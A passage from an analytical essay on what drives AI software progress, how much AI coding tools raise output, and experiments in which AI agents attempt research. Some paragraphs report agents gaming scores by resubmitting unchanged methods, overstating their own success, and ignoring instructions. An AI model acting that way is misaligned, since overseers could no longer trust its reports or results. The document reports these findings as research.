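The baseline estimate rests on better data, but it falls below 1 when Whitfill and Wu calculate compute prices differently, and for the years since 2020 it is too imprecise to rule out 1. Labs also bought more compute because they had learned that larger models work better, but in the equation those purchases count as a response to cheaper chips. Davidson's guess, which corresponds to an elasticity between 0.83 and 1, is therefore about as plausible as it was before the study.

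### Ideas whose benefit grows with scale

Other researchers have tried to break software progress down into its causes. They usually start from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which fitted a statistical model to more than 200 language models. It estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, fell about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. The method infers this total from the models' results and does not identify the inventions behind it.

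Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, estimated how much compute individual inventions had saved. They trained a small modern Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and replaced one component at a time with an older version, such as an older method for adjusting the network's weights or keeping track of word order. They then measured how much more compute the network needed to predict text equally well. Most changes had saved less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the move to the Transformer from the older LSTM design, saved a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 obtained by multiplying the individual savings. Adding other papers' estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into units, and networks that use only some of their parts at a time brings the total to about 76, which leaves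 a factor of 290 unexplained.

Their explanation is that some inventions save more compute the more compute a lab uses. To test this, they trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes, up to about 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach modest accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach higher accuracy. By contrast, a Transformer without the improvements made since 2017 needed more compute than a modern one by about the same factor at every size.

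Gundlach and colleagues then extended these trends to the compute of notable models in 2023:

- The switch from LSTMs to Transformers saves a factor of 352.
- A better balance between model size and training data saves a factor of 3.7. An influential rule from 2020 had led to models that were too large for their data, and a 2022 paper corrected it.
- Everything else they counted saves a factor of 2.6.

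The product is about 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, where multiplied gains add up, the Transformer and the corrected balance account for 88 per cent of it. The product is smaller than 22,000 by a factor of 6.5, which might come from data, smaller inventions or errors in the trends.

Such errors could be large, because the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 arithmetic operations and the 2023 models used over 100,000 times as many. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two slopes by 25 per cent either way, the two big changes still made up most of the total. But they note that few people have studied how to tune LSTMs at large sizes, and better tuning might shrink the gap. They also have no evidence of how labs balanced model size and data in those years.

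If this analysis is right, growth in compute accounts for part of what looks like a steady stream of inventions. A lab that adopts the Transformer once and then trains ever larger models becomes 63 per cent more efficient each year when measured against an LSTM, but no more efficient against an earlier Transformer. For small models, trained with around 10^16 operations, the estimated algorithmic progress over the whole decade is only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold hardware gain that Moore's law would give.

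### Better data

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025) thinks this kind of accounting overlooks the main cause, which is better training data. He compares two openly available models, Meta's Llama 2 and Alibaba's newer Qwen3, which performs far better despite a nearly identical architecture and training set-up. Llama 2 learned mostly from loosely filtered web pages, while Qwen3 had more data, including large amounts of machine-written mathematics, code and test questions aimed at the abilities that benchmarks measure. Labs also pay for expert answers and for practice environments, in which a model learns by trial and error on copies of real websites and programs. Millidge puts the annual revenue of two suppliers of such data, Scale AI and Surge AI, at about a billion dollars each.

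He admits that he is relying on experience rather than detailed evidence, and proposes a test: train old and new architectures on old and new data with the same compute. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran a similar test. They took published training recipes and public text datasets from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on combinations of the two, and compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 operations, the newest data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12 relative to the oldest, and the newest recipe reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Changing both reduced it by a factor of only about 15, well short of the 44 expected if the two gains multiplied.

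Their result may not carry over to frontier models. A small model has limited capacity, so the quality of its training text matters a great deal, while a large one can absorb mediocre text without much harm. Heavy filtering also leaves too little text to train a large model without repeating it many times. Patel and Han think the recipe changes may have mattered most in a way their measure misses. Many of these changes let labs train much larger networks without training breaking down or running out of memory. They also did not test machine-written data, on which Millidge's case partly depends.

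### Where the accounts conflict

Anson Ho, giving his own views in Epoch AI's 2026 essay *The least understood driver of AI progress*, finds both explanations plausible but doubts that either accounts for the full rate of progress. If efficiency had improved tenfold a year, it would have risen a millionfold in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, yet the two models are fairly similar in design.

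The results conflict partly because the studies cover different periods. The Transformer appeared in 2017, before the period that Patel and Han cover, so they could not have found its effect. The two sets of experiments roughly agree on the smaller changes to architecture and training since then, with a factor of 2.6 in one and 3.7 in the other. Data can therefore be the main driver of progress in a period without a big invention like the Transformer, which dominates a period that includes it.

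The two studies also measure different things. Gundlach and colleagues measure how well a model predicts text, while Patel and Han use benchmark scores, which improve when the training data resemble the questions. A commenter on the Gundlach paper adds, in *I don’t think it helps support the idea that it’s data and not algorithms*, that the 22,000-fold total is also based on text prediction, so better data may not be the missing factor.

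The size of the data effect is disputed. Gundlach and colleagues attribute a factor of at most 3 to data, based on a comparison in which most older web datasets were within about a factor of 3 of one another. The same study reports a tenfold gain for its own newer dataset, close to Patel and Han's estimate of 12. Nobody has published the full test at frontier scale.

Advances in both architecture and data give some support to the view that progress consists of many small findings. Architecture has improved through many small changes after 2017, but they add up to little. Data has improved through countless decisions about what to filter, mix and generate, and the total gain may be large. Some findings barely show up in either measure. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes a series of changes since 2019 that let models handle long texts without exhausting the chips' memory.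 These changes make work with long texts practical, a benefit that tests on short passages don't measure.

### What each account means for a coding lead

If progress comes mainly from ideas that work better at larger scale, the lab with the most compute has the advantage. Gundlach and colleagues' figures imply that ten times the compute makes the gain from the Transformer roughly twice as large, so a lab with more compute benefits more from the same published idea. It is also better placed to find the next such idea, which may look unimpressive in small experiments. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who worked on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, on the opposite problem, that many changes "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Coding agents cannot give a lab more chips, but they can help it use the ones it has. FlashAttention, for example, is a program that speeds up a central step of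 the Transformer without reducing the number of operations. Gains of this kind come from programming, and statistics that count operations leave them out.

If progress comes from many small findings, that would favour the lab that runs the most experiments, and better agents directly help a lab run more if it has spare chips. But finding twice as many improvements does not double the benefit. In both sets of experiments, the combined gain was well below the product of the separate gains because improvements overlap.

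A coding lead would help most if better data has driven AI progress, because practice environments and the programs that filter text or check a model's answers are all software. Ryan Greenblatt, whom Patel and Han cite, points out that many past improvements in data look like ones automated researchers could find by trying variations and seeing which produces the best model. Cunningham and colleagues think that filtering web text gives a one-time boost, but that data for later training may be easier to expand and automate.

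Money can buy much of the same thing, though. OpenAI and Anthropic already spend billions of dollars on data, according to Epoch AI, and a rival can hire the same suppliers or train on the outputs of a stronger model. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of the original model's ability with about 3 per cent of the training compute. Millidge concludes that if models need experts to cover each skill in such detail, they probably still lack the ability to learn that AGI would require, and that filling in skills one at a time would be slow and very expensive.

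Data seems to explain the most recent progress better than ideas that depend on scale. Epoch AI notes in an essay that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and ideas that depend on scale cannot easily explain that. This strengthens the case for coding agents somewhat, and it weakens the case that compute alone decides the race. But the direct evidence comes from models thousands of times smaller than frontier models.

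### The yearly rate of software progress

Estimates of how fast software improves differ so much that they support opposite forecasts. The table shows four estimates of the factor by which the compute needed for a given ability falls each year. The last column gives the returns to research, calculated with the formula from the growth models and assuming that research inputs triple every year.

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Range | Implied r |
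|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Public recipes and data, small models, 2019–2025 | 1.57× | 1.49–1.65× | 0.4 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012–2023, extrapolated to large models | 2.1× | not given | 0.7 |
| Ho and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5–64× | 1.0 |
| Epoch AI | All stages of training, personal best guess | 10× | 2–50× | 2.1 |

The values fall on both sides of 1, the threshold for acceleration, so the forecast depends on which row is used. The low figures leave out much of what labs do. Patel and Han used public data and small models, and neither set of experiments covers the later training that taught models to reason. The high figures rely on limited data about models whose training compute is mostly secret.

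One common method is to compare models of about equal ability and track how quickly the compute behind them falls. This can go badly wrong, as an example from Epoch AI shows. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute. If that pace continued for a year, compute needs would fall by a factor of 5^12, or more than 200 million. In a 2025 analysis, Scher applied the same method across many levels of ability and found that compute needs fell by a median factor of 16 a year. His overall guess is a factor of 20, with a range from 2 to 200.

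The other method fits a statistical model to compute, ability and release date together. Ho and colleagues used this method and assumed that every lab has equally good software at any given time. Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could make the estimated growth rate as much as nine times too high. It also removes the differences between labs before the analysis begins, so even an accurate industry-wide rate cannot show whether the lab with the best coding model improves its software faster than the others.

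In Epoch AI's essay, Ho takes the fast rate seriously but still considers a software intelligence explosion less likely than before. A rate of 10 instead of 3 raises the estimated returns to research, but those returns are lower if much of the gain came from larger training runs rather than researchers' work. Ho puts the chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year at about 15 per cent, within Davidson's range of 10 to 40 per cent for a similar leap.

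### When AI does the research

All of these studies cover a period in which people did the research. During that time, the compute used for notable models rose about fourfold a year, staff numbers climbed, and labs spent more on data. Because these inputs grew together, it is hard to estimate how much each contributed to progress. Chan and colleagues cite estimates by Ho and Whitfill that put r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. If r stayed at that level after full automation and nothing else slowed the research, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. But this forecast is for a lab with a fixed supply of compute, and the estimates of r come from years when compute was growing.

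Cunningham and colleagues suggest that growing compute may have steered researchers towards ideas that suit large runs. If so, we also can't infer much from the record about how many good ideas exist for small runs. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* separates the question that matters, how far algorithms could improve with compute held constant, from the easier questions that existing data can answer.

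The sources of progress are also changing. Most of the estimates concern pre-training, but Patel and Han attribute many of the gains of the past two years to reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving a score. According to Chan and colleagues, the supply of web text will grow too slowly to sustain even the current pace beyond 2028, so labs will depend more on data that models produce by attempting tasks.

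## Studies of programmers and surveys of researchers

The statistics above cover years when people wrote nearly all the code. More recent studies of programmers who leave much of the coding to AI bear on the first two steps of the argument, that AI makes engineers more productive and that this leads to more finished work. Nearly all of these studies cover ordinary programmers. The evidence on AI research from outside the labs is mostly interviews and forecasts.

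### METR's trials and survey

In early 2025 METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, randomly assigning each of 246 programming tasks to allow or forbid AI. The developers took 19 per cent longer with AI, though they believed it had made them faster. METR puts the average gap between belief and measurement at 40 percentage points. The slowdown with early 2025 tools is weak evidence about current ones. The gap is of more lasting interest, because METR knows of no other study that measured both the perceived and the actual gain for the same people.

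METR ran a second trial in late 2025 and considers both trials hard to interpret. Developers in these trials choose their tasks knowing they may have to do them without AI, so they plausibly choose a different mix of tasks than they would if they could always use AI. Trials may also become more expensive, because the extra effort of doing a task without AI keeps growing.

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 129 academics and doctoral students. It asked how much faster AI made them and how much more valuable their work had become. The answers can differ because AI changes what people choose to do. Suppose a researcher spends a tenth of the week using AI to build a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Without AI, the same week's work would have taken 3.9 weeks (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30),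 so the researcher is 3.9 times as fast. But the value of the work rises by much less, because the website adds little and the researcher would not have built it without AI.

The median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in value, depending on how METR worded the question. With one wording, respondents estimated the gain in value at 1.3-fold for March 2025 and 2-fold for March 2026, and expected 2.5-fold for March 2027.

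These figures are probably too high. The 1.3 for March 2025 is close to what the developers in the first trial believed at about that time, but the trial measured a slowdown. METR's own staff, who know that result well, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR also examined seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2 per cent of the people it emailed replied, and they may be unusually interested in AI.

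METR suspects that surveys inside Anthropic also overstate the gain, because staff count time saved on work they would otherwise have skipped. One such survey of 130 employees, described in Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained*, produced the fourfold estimate that Cunningham and colleagues used in their calculation.

### Two field studies of programmers

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling, within a year, the number of pull requests each engineer merged. A pull request is a set of code changes that a programmer submits for review, and merging adds them to the shared code. The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools, so its gains are probably near the top of what ordinary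 firms can expect.

Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. To separate the effect of AI from other changes at the company, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, relative to developers whose AI use did not change over the same months. Their main estimate is a smaller increase, by a factor of 1.46. Output rose about 12 per cent as soon as a developer started using AI, and the rest of the gain built up with further use. Part of the later gain may reflect reverse causation, since productive developers also use AI more.

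The size of the effect is uncertain. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, give average gains of 14 and 18 per cent, neither statistically significant at the usual level. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows over time.

The developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. But the added output required far more AI. Monthly spending per developer on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose 20-fold, from $42 in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold. A software company can easily afford this, but at an AI lab, the chips that run the agents could otherwise run experiments.

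The gain also depended on the age of the code. Adopting AI raised output by 44 per cent in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12 per cent in older ones, too little to distinguish from zero. He and his colleagues see a parallel with METR's first trial, in which developers worked on mature open-source projects. A lab that works mostly in new code could therefore gain more than one with equally good agents and a decades-old code base.

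In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They distinguish three kinds of AI tools. Autocomplete suggests code as the programmer types, interactive agents work alongside the programmer, and autonomous agents carry out a task alone. They matched each adopter of these tools with a developer who had been about equally active on the same date a year earlier, and compared the two for 30 weeks.

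The table shows activity in weeks 21 to 30 as a multiple of its level before adoption. The first column of figures adds up the average effects of all three kinds of tool. Each of the other columns shows how adopting one company's interactive agent changed the developers' own output.

| Stage | All tools | Claude Code | OpenAI Codex | GitHub's agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 17.3× | 10.8× | 8.9× | 5.7× |
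| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 2.8× | 3.0× | 1.9× | 1.4× |
| Pull requests | 2.5× | 2.5× | 1.6× | 1.2× |
| Projects worked on | 1.5× | 1.5× | 1.1× | 1.1× |
| Releases | 1.3× | 1.3× | 1.0× | 1.0× |

Commits rose by 180 per cent, but releases, the finished versions that developers publish, rose by only 30 per cent. This comparison slightly exaggerates the gap, because autonomous agents add commits but cannot publish releases. Excluding agents, commits rose by about 145 per cent. Releases also vary in size, and a team that publishes once a month may be putting more into each version.

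Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app marketplaces. The number of new apps rose moderately overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. Either the additional apps are poor or people have not found them yet.

The columns for single tools come closest to a comparison between labs. Relative to their earlier output, Claude Code users gained 54 per cent more in commits than Codex users. The difference falls to 29 per cent for releases, where neither Codex nor GitHub's agent had a measurable effect. The tools may not be the cause of these differences, since Demirer and colleagues note that Claude Code, which people mainly operate by typing commands, may attract more skilled programmers.

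Some evidence suggests that better models help. Among developers who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its launch, the gain in commits declined and then levelled off under two successive Anthropic models, then rose sharply after the company released a third, Opus 4.5. He et al. could not confirm such an effect in their own data. As a check, they tested for a jump in August 2025, which they treated as a month without a new model, and found one as large as the jumps after the releases they were studying.

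### Why so little of the extra code becomes finished software

Demirer and colleagues explain the drop with a model of production in which lines of code become files, then commits, pull requests, projects and finally releases. Each stage combines the output of the previous one with more human effort. The model uses the same kind of formula that critics of a software intelligence explosion apply to labour and compute. Fitting it to the autocomplete results gives an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 and a weight of 0.75 on the output of the previous stage. With an elasticity this low, extra code can hardly replace the effort of the people who have to check and combine it.

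With the fitted values, the formula predicts less than 10 per cent more releases even if AI could write unlimited code and nothing else changed. Autocomplete roughly tripled the number of lines changed, for which the formula predicts about 9 per cent more releases, and developers published 10 per cent more. But interactive agents raised releases by 20 per cent, probably because they also help with later stages, such as preparing pull requests. If this is right, a lab gains little from a model that only writes code faster than its rival's, and more from one that can take over another stage of the work. The numbers are rough, since Demirer and colleagues fitted two values to five data points and call their model highly stylised.

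Code review became a bottleneck at the company that He and colleagues studied. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from 39 to 21 per cent. The share that AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent, so the company kept up by automating review as well. Developers did not later reverse a larger proportion of changes, so quality probably did not drop suddenly, though this measure would miss code that is merely harder to maintain.

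An AI lab might do better than these programmers, because much research code serves a single experiment and nobody has to maintain it for years or find users for it. But a lab also has stages that most software firms lack, such as waiting for chips and judging whether a result will hold at a larger scale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the evidence on automating AI research mixed. It adds that this evidence leaves out the difficulty of managing ambiguous goals and the long time it takes to learn whether a change to an algorithm improved a model.

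If one part of the work used to take a little over a third of the time, making it 2.8 times as fast gives an overall gain of 30 per cent under the share-of-time formula. That share could be much larger or smaller in AI research, and researchers are best placed to know.

### What AI researchers say limits them

In 2024 Epoch AI's David Owen interviewed eight AI researchers about the tasks in their work and when AI might do them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) says the interviews suggested partial automation of time-consuming engineering work. But a participant in a later forecasting study cited the same interviews as evidence that novelty and open-ended planning are important for greatly speeding up research.

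For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, including 11 who worked or had worked at frontier labs. Seventeen expected AI to progress from helping with code to doing research on its own. A scientist at a frontier lab came closest to Brin's view, saying that a model that is really good at coding is "almost already very good at ML R&D" and perhaps needs only a little more work. The same scientist called human time "a very key constraint on progress", but expected this constraint to disappear once models could reliably evaluate their own answers, which depends more on judgement than on programming.

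Other participants also treated labour as the scarce input. A former lab researcher suggested that spending $100,000 on computing power to run AI systems that do research might replace $1,000,000 of salaries. If so, labs would gain a great deal by using more of their chips this way. *When AI starts writing itself*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, likewise describes AI research as labour-intensive, with much of the work consisting of adjusting settings, running thousands of tests and comparing the results.

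Other limits had at least as much support. Participants named compute as a possible constraint in 11 of Field and colleagues' interviews, and data in five. Fifteen participants distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected ideas to be harder to automate. Two of them thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI can already produce plenty. A doctoral student pointed out that most research ideas are mediocre and a few matter enormously. Even experts with decades of experience struggle to recognise those few, and a model trained on past examples tends to learn what is typical. Davidson estimates in Transformer that the number of top researchers behind the biggest innovations might be only in the "double digits". If he is right, extra help with implementation is a poor substitute for such people.

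Field and colleagues interviewed a professor who saw no obstacle to automating a doctoral student's work. He described much of AI research as an enormous search through possible designs and settings, which AI could do with enough compute. Such a search would require less good judgement but more experiments, so chips would become more important.

These views are compatible, because implementation can take up most of a researcher's day now and still stop being the main limit once agents take it over. The interviews are therefore better evidence for a large first gain from coding agents than for a gain that continues as the agents improve. Greater automation may not speed up progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that labs may need it just to maintain their current pace.

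Researchers at frontier labs mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Lab staff may know more, and one former employee told Field and colleagues that people inside the labs had watched earlier objections turn out to be wrong. But labs depend on investors and benefit from high expectations, and people who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join them. Academics face pressures too, and one doctoral student said that raising the subject in a university could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

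The sample adds to the doubt, because only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to take part, and many of them had published on AI that improves itself or came through personal recommendations. Field sorted the answers into themes by himself, so the counts partly reflect his interpretation. The interviews are therefore weak evidence of how many researchers hold each view, though they are good evidence of the reasons researchers give.

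### Forecasts of acceleration

METR (2025) ran a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, which asked 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) how likely AI progress was to triple in speed. The study defined a tripling as effective compute (chips and better algorithms combined) growing as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median probability was 20 per cent among the experts and 8 per cent among the superforecasters.

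METR then asked them to suppose that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18 per cent, but the experts' median barely moved, to 20.5 per cent. Both groups thought they would learn little from success on day-long research tasks, partly because many already expected AI to master the test. One participant called superhuman coding "essentially the baseline scenario". Most participants evidently did not think that excellent coding agents, or even agents that did well on much longer projects, would probably triple the pace of progress.

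However, the experts considered a tripling more likely than not if a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers. Some superforecasters remained much more sceptical. A large acceleration in software alone could fall short of a tripling, because effective compute also includes growth in the number of chips, which both groups thought unlikely to speed up much.

METR considers the results only suggestive. The groups were tiny, only one of the experts had a doctorate in computer science, and some participants seem to have understood the definitions differently. The forecasts also predate the last part of the period covered by the two field studies, when Claude Code's effect rose sharply.

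People at the labs expect change much sooner. In early 2026, Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion* reported that many of them thought their own jobs would soon be automated, and some thought it plausible that this would happen by the end of the year. In October 2026, Gladstone AI, an American company that studies the security risks of AI, published a report based partly on interviews with staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The staff expected full recursive self-improvement to begin within 3 to 12 months, or possibly sooner if governments did not intervene, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения*.

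These interviewees can see unreleased models and internal results, so their forecast deserves some weight. But it concerns a process that would make their employers far more valuable, and lab staff have the same reasons to believe in it that Field's participants described. Other insiders were more cautious. In a survey of 12 senior staff for Google DeepMind's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, which iXBT covers in the same article, respondents said people were still essential for choosing research directions, designing experiments and diagnosing problems in training.

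Even if the Gladstone interviewees are right about the timing, it does not follow that the lab with the best coding model will reach artificial general intelligence first. The interviewees work for three competing companies. If each was describing their own employer's prospects, all three labs would reach self-improvement within nine months of one another, and their order would depend on differences too small for such a forecast to show.

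## Experiments that give AI agents research to do

The most direct way to learn how much of AI research an agent can do is to give it research tasks. In such experiments, agents have beaten skilled people at making a program run faster, where a timer scores every attempt. But they have failed to write acceptable papers on open questions, where they had to decide what to try and whether the result was good enough.

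### Making a training program faster

Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3× in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52× in April 2026. Anthropic says a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4×.

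The 52× figure is how much faster the program ran, not how much faster anyone did research. The same speed-up on a lab's real training runs would be equivalent to having 52 times as many chips, but Anthropic warns against reading the result that way. The speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, and a frontier lab has presumably removed most of the obvious waste from its own code. The comparison over time is more informative. In eleven months, Claude went from somewhat below what a person manages on the same task in a working day to far above it.

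Gains are much smaller when people have already tuned the code. The LessWrong post *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes a test in which models had to train a small image-recognition network faster without losing accuracy. The best existing program took 1.98 seconds on one chip. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not improve on it, so the testers let them start from an older program that took 2.59 seconds. In a similar contest, entrants train a small language model to a set level of performance in as few steps as possible. The AI company Prime Intellect started its agents from a tuned version that needed 3,290 steps, when the best claimed record was 2,600, only about a fifth lower.

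In all these tasks, someone other than the agents chose the program, the goal and the scoring method. A lab with better agents can expect more efficient code, but the tasks do not test whether the agents would have picked a problem worth solving.

### Automated alignment researchers

Alignment researchers try to make AI models behave as their developers intend. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 ten known failures to correct. These included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and obeying harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards.

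For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a way to train a small open model, wrote the code and trained the model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the model on three to five benchmarks, and the agent posted the result to a shared forum before trying again. The agents could not use benchmark questions or copy answers from a stronger model, and a method did not count if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities. For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents never saw. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

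Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 researchers who had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. The researchers contributed 30 ideas on seven of the failures and had up to eight hours to develop each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

This comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers could not revise an idea after seeing how it scored, while the agents' result is the best of about 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. The strict scoring also put untested ideas at a disadvantage. An idea got zero if it failed to improve even one of the benchmarks or clearly harmed general ability, and on three of the seven failures every human idea got zero. A single trial run might have revealed the problem. Researchers at frontier labs might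 also have had better ideas.

People had more chance to adjust their work in an earlier Anthropic experiment, in which a weak model supervised the training of a stronger one. A score of 0 meant that the strong model did no better than the weak one, and 1 meant that it did as well as it would after training on correct answers. Anthropic reports that two researchers reached 0.23 after spending seven days tuning four existing methods, while nine agents reached 0.97 in five days for about $18,000. However, the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized production models.

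Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose the direction in another 30, and the two groups did about equally well. This is evidence against the idea that agents need people to choose their research. But a poor choice in this set-up used only half an hour on one chip, and the score showed it immediately. Good judgement matters much less when each attempt takes so little time and computing power. Chen and colleagues expect slower progress on failures that appear only after an agent has worked for days, because each test would require a long run.

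The agents mostly stayed close to published work. For sycophancy, 98 per cent of their methods used the same basic training technique. When Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that a language model rated novel enough, the winning methods scored higher for novelty than the human ideas. In a separate behavioural test, the more novel method did much better on power-seeking but worse on sycophancy. The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually by resubmitting an unchanged method, which could score higher by chance.

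In the part of the study closest to recursive self-improvement, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The agent tried over 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best brought the model's alignment score to 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. A lab's current model can therefore do some of the work on its successor. But the agent only created training data, the score covered just the ten failures the agent was trying to correct, and the early version had already received some alignment training.

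All these results depend on a score that researchers can trust. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that alignment research also includes vague tasks whose results are hard to check. Automated work on these tasks could look convincing and still contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, so a lab that sped it up would not necessarily learn more.

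### Rediscovering an unseen training method

A task can have a clear score and still require a new idea. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes one such task, Epoch AI's InnovationEval. It tests whether agents can find a method as good as a recent machine-learning invention that the models had never seen. The invention was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a training technique in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The agents could run experiments to see how well their own methods worked.

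The agents used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, but their best attempts achieved 15 per cent of the improvement that SDPO brings. The article is subtitled "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise", a warning that agents' reports of their own success are unreliable. A lab would have to check those reports, which would take up some of the time that the agents save.

The agents did much worse here than in the alignment experiments, probably because they had to invent a new method, while Chen and colleagues' agents could get far by combining and adjusting published techniques. Still, the standard was demanding. Owen and Bye picked SDPO after it had been published and had succeeded, and an ordinary researcher with the same budget might not have matched it either. A test on one invention also can't show how often agents would succeed.

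### Two unpublished papers

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents questions with no fixed score. They took the main research question from each of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public. One question was how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data is given data unlike what it has seen before. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

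Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, further credits for experiments, and full web access. The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 on a six-point scale.

The agents handled the engineering well. Without help, they reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments. Only one fault, in the software that ran the agents, needed a person to fix it. Before the experiments, 9 of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

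Both reviewers also found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. The agents did worse at deciding whether an idea deserved more work. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five, when a quick test looked promising. A later comparison with a rival method overturned the paper's main claim. The other agent tried six approaches and dropped them all within 14 hours, after small tests with artificial changes to the data. It then argued that no such detector could exist, which the reviewer Viet Nguyen called "a huge leap".

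The agents also received plenty of warning. An AI reviewer that saw only the finished drafts never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the same objections as the human reviewers. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, which made the papers more careful but no more interesting. A researcher might have started again or designed a stronger experiment.

The two agents handled time and money just as badly. They spent only $1,130 and $1,235 of their $3,000, according to the trade publication R&D World. One declared its paper finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection by the AI reviewer. Both ignored instructions about how long to explore, and both papers exceeded the conference's page limit. Agents stop early in other tests too. In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave agents ten hours on one chip to train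 small models. Kirgis and colleagues point out that to get results from GPT-5.5, the testers had to tell it to continue each time it stopped early.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second task with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, Codex. This agent worked with real data but still produced nothing new. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying hypotheses, and had little left to test the best one properly.

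### Whether judgement is the limit

The agents in these experiments implement research well but often make poor choices about it. This supports the view that judgement will become the limit on progress once agents do the implementation, though there are several objections to this conclusion.

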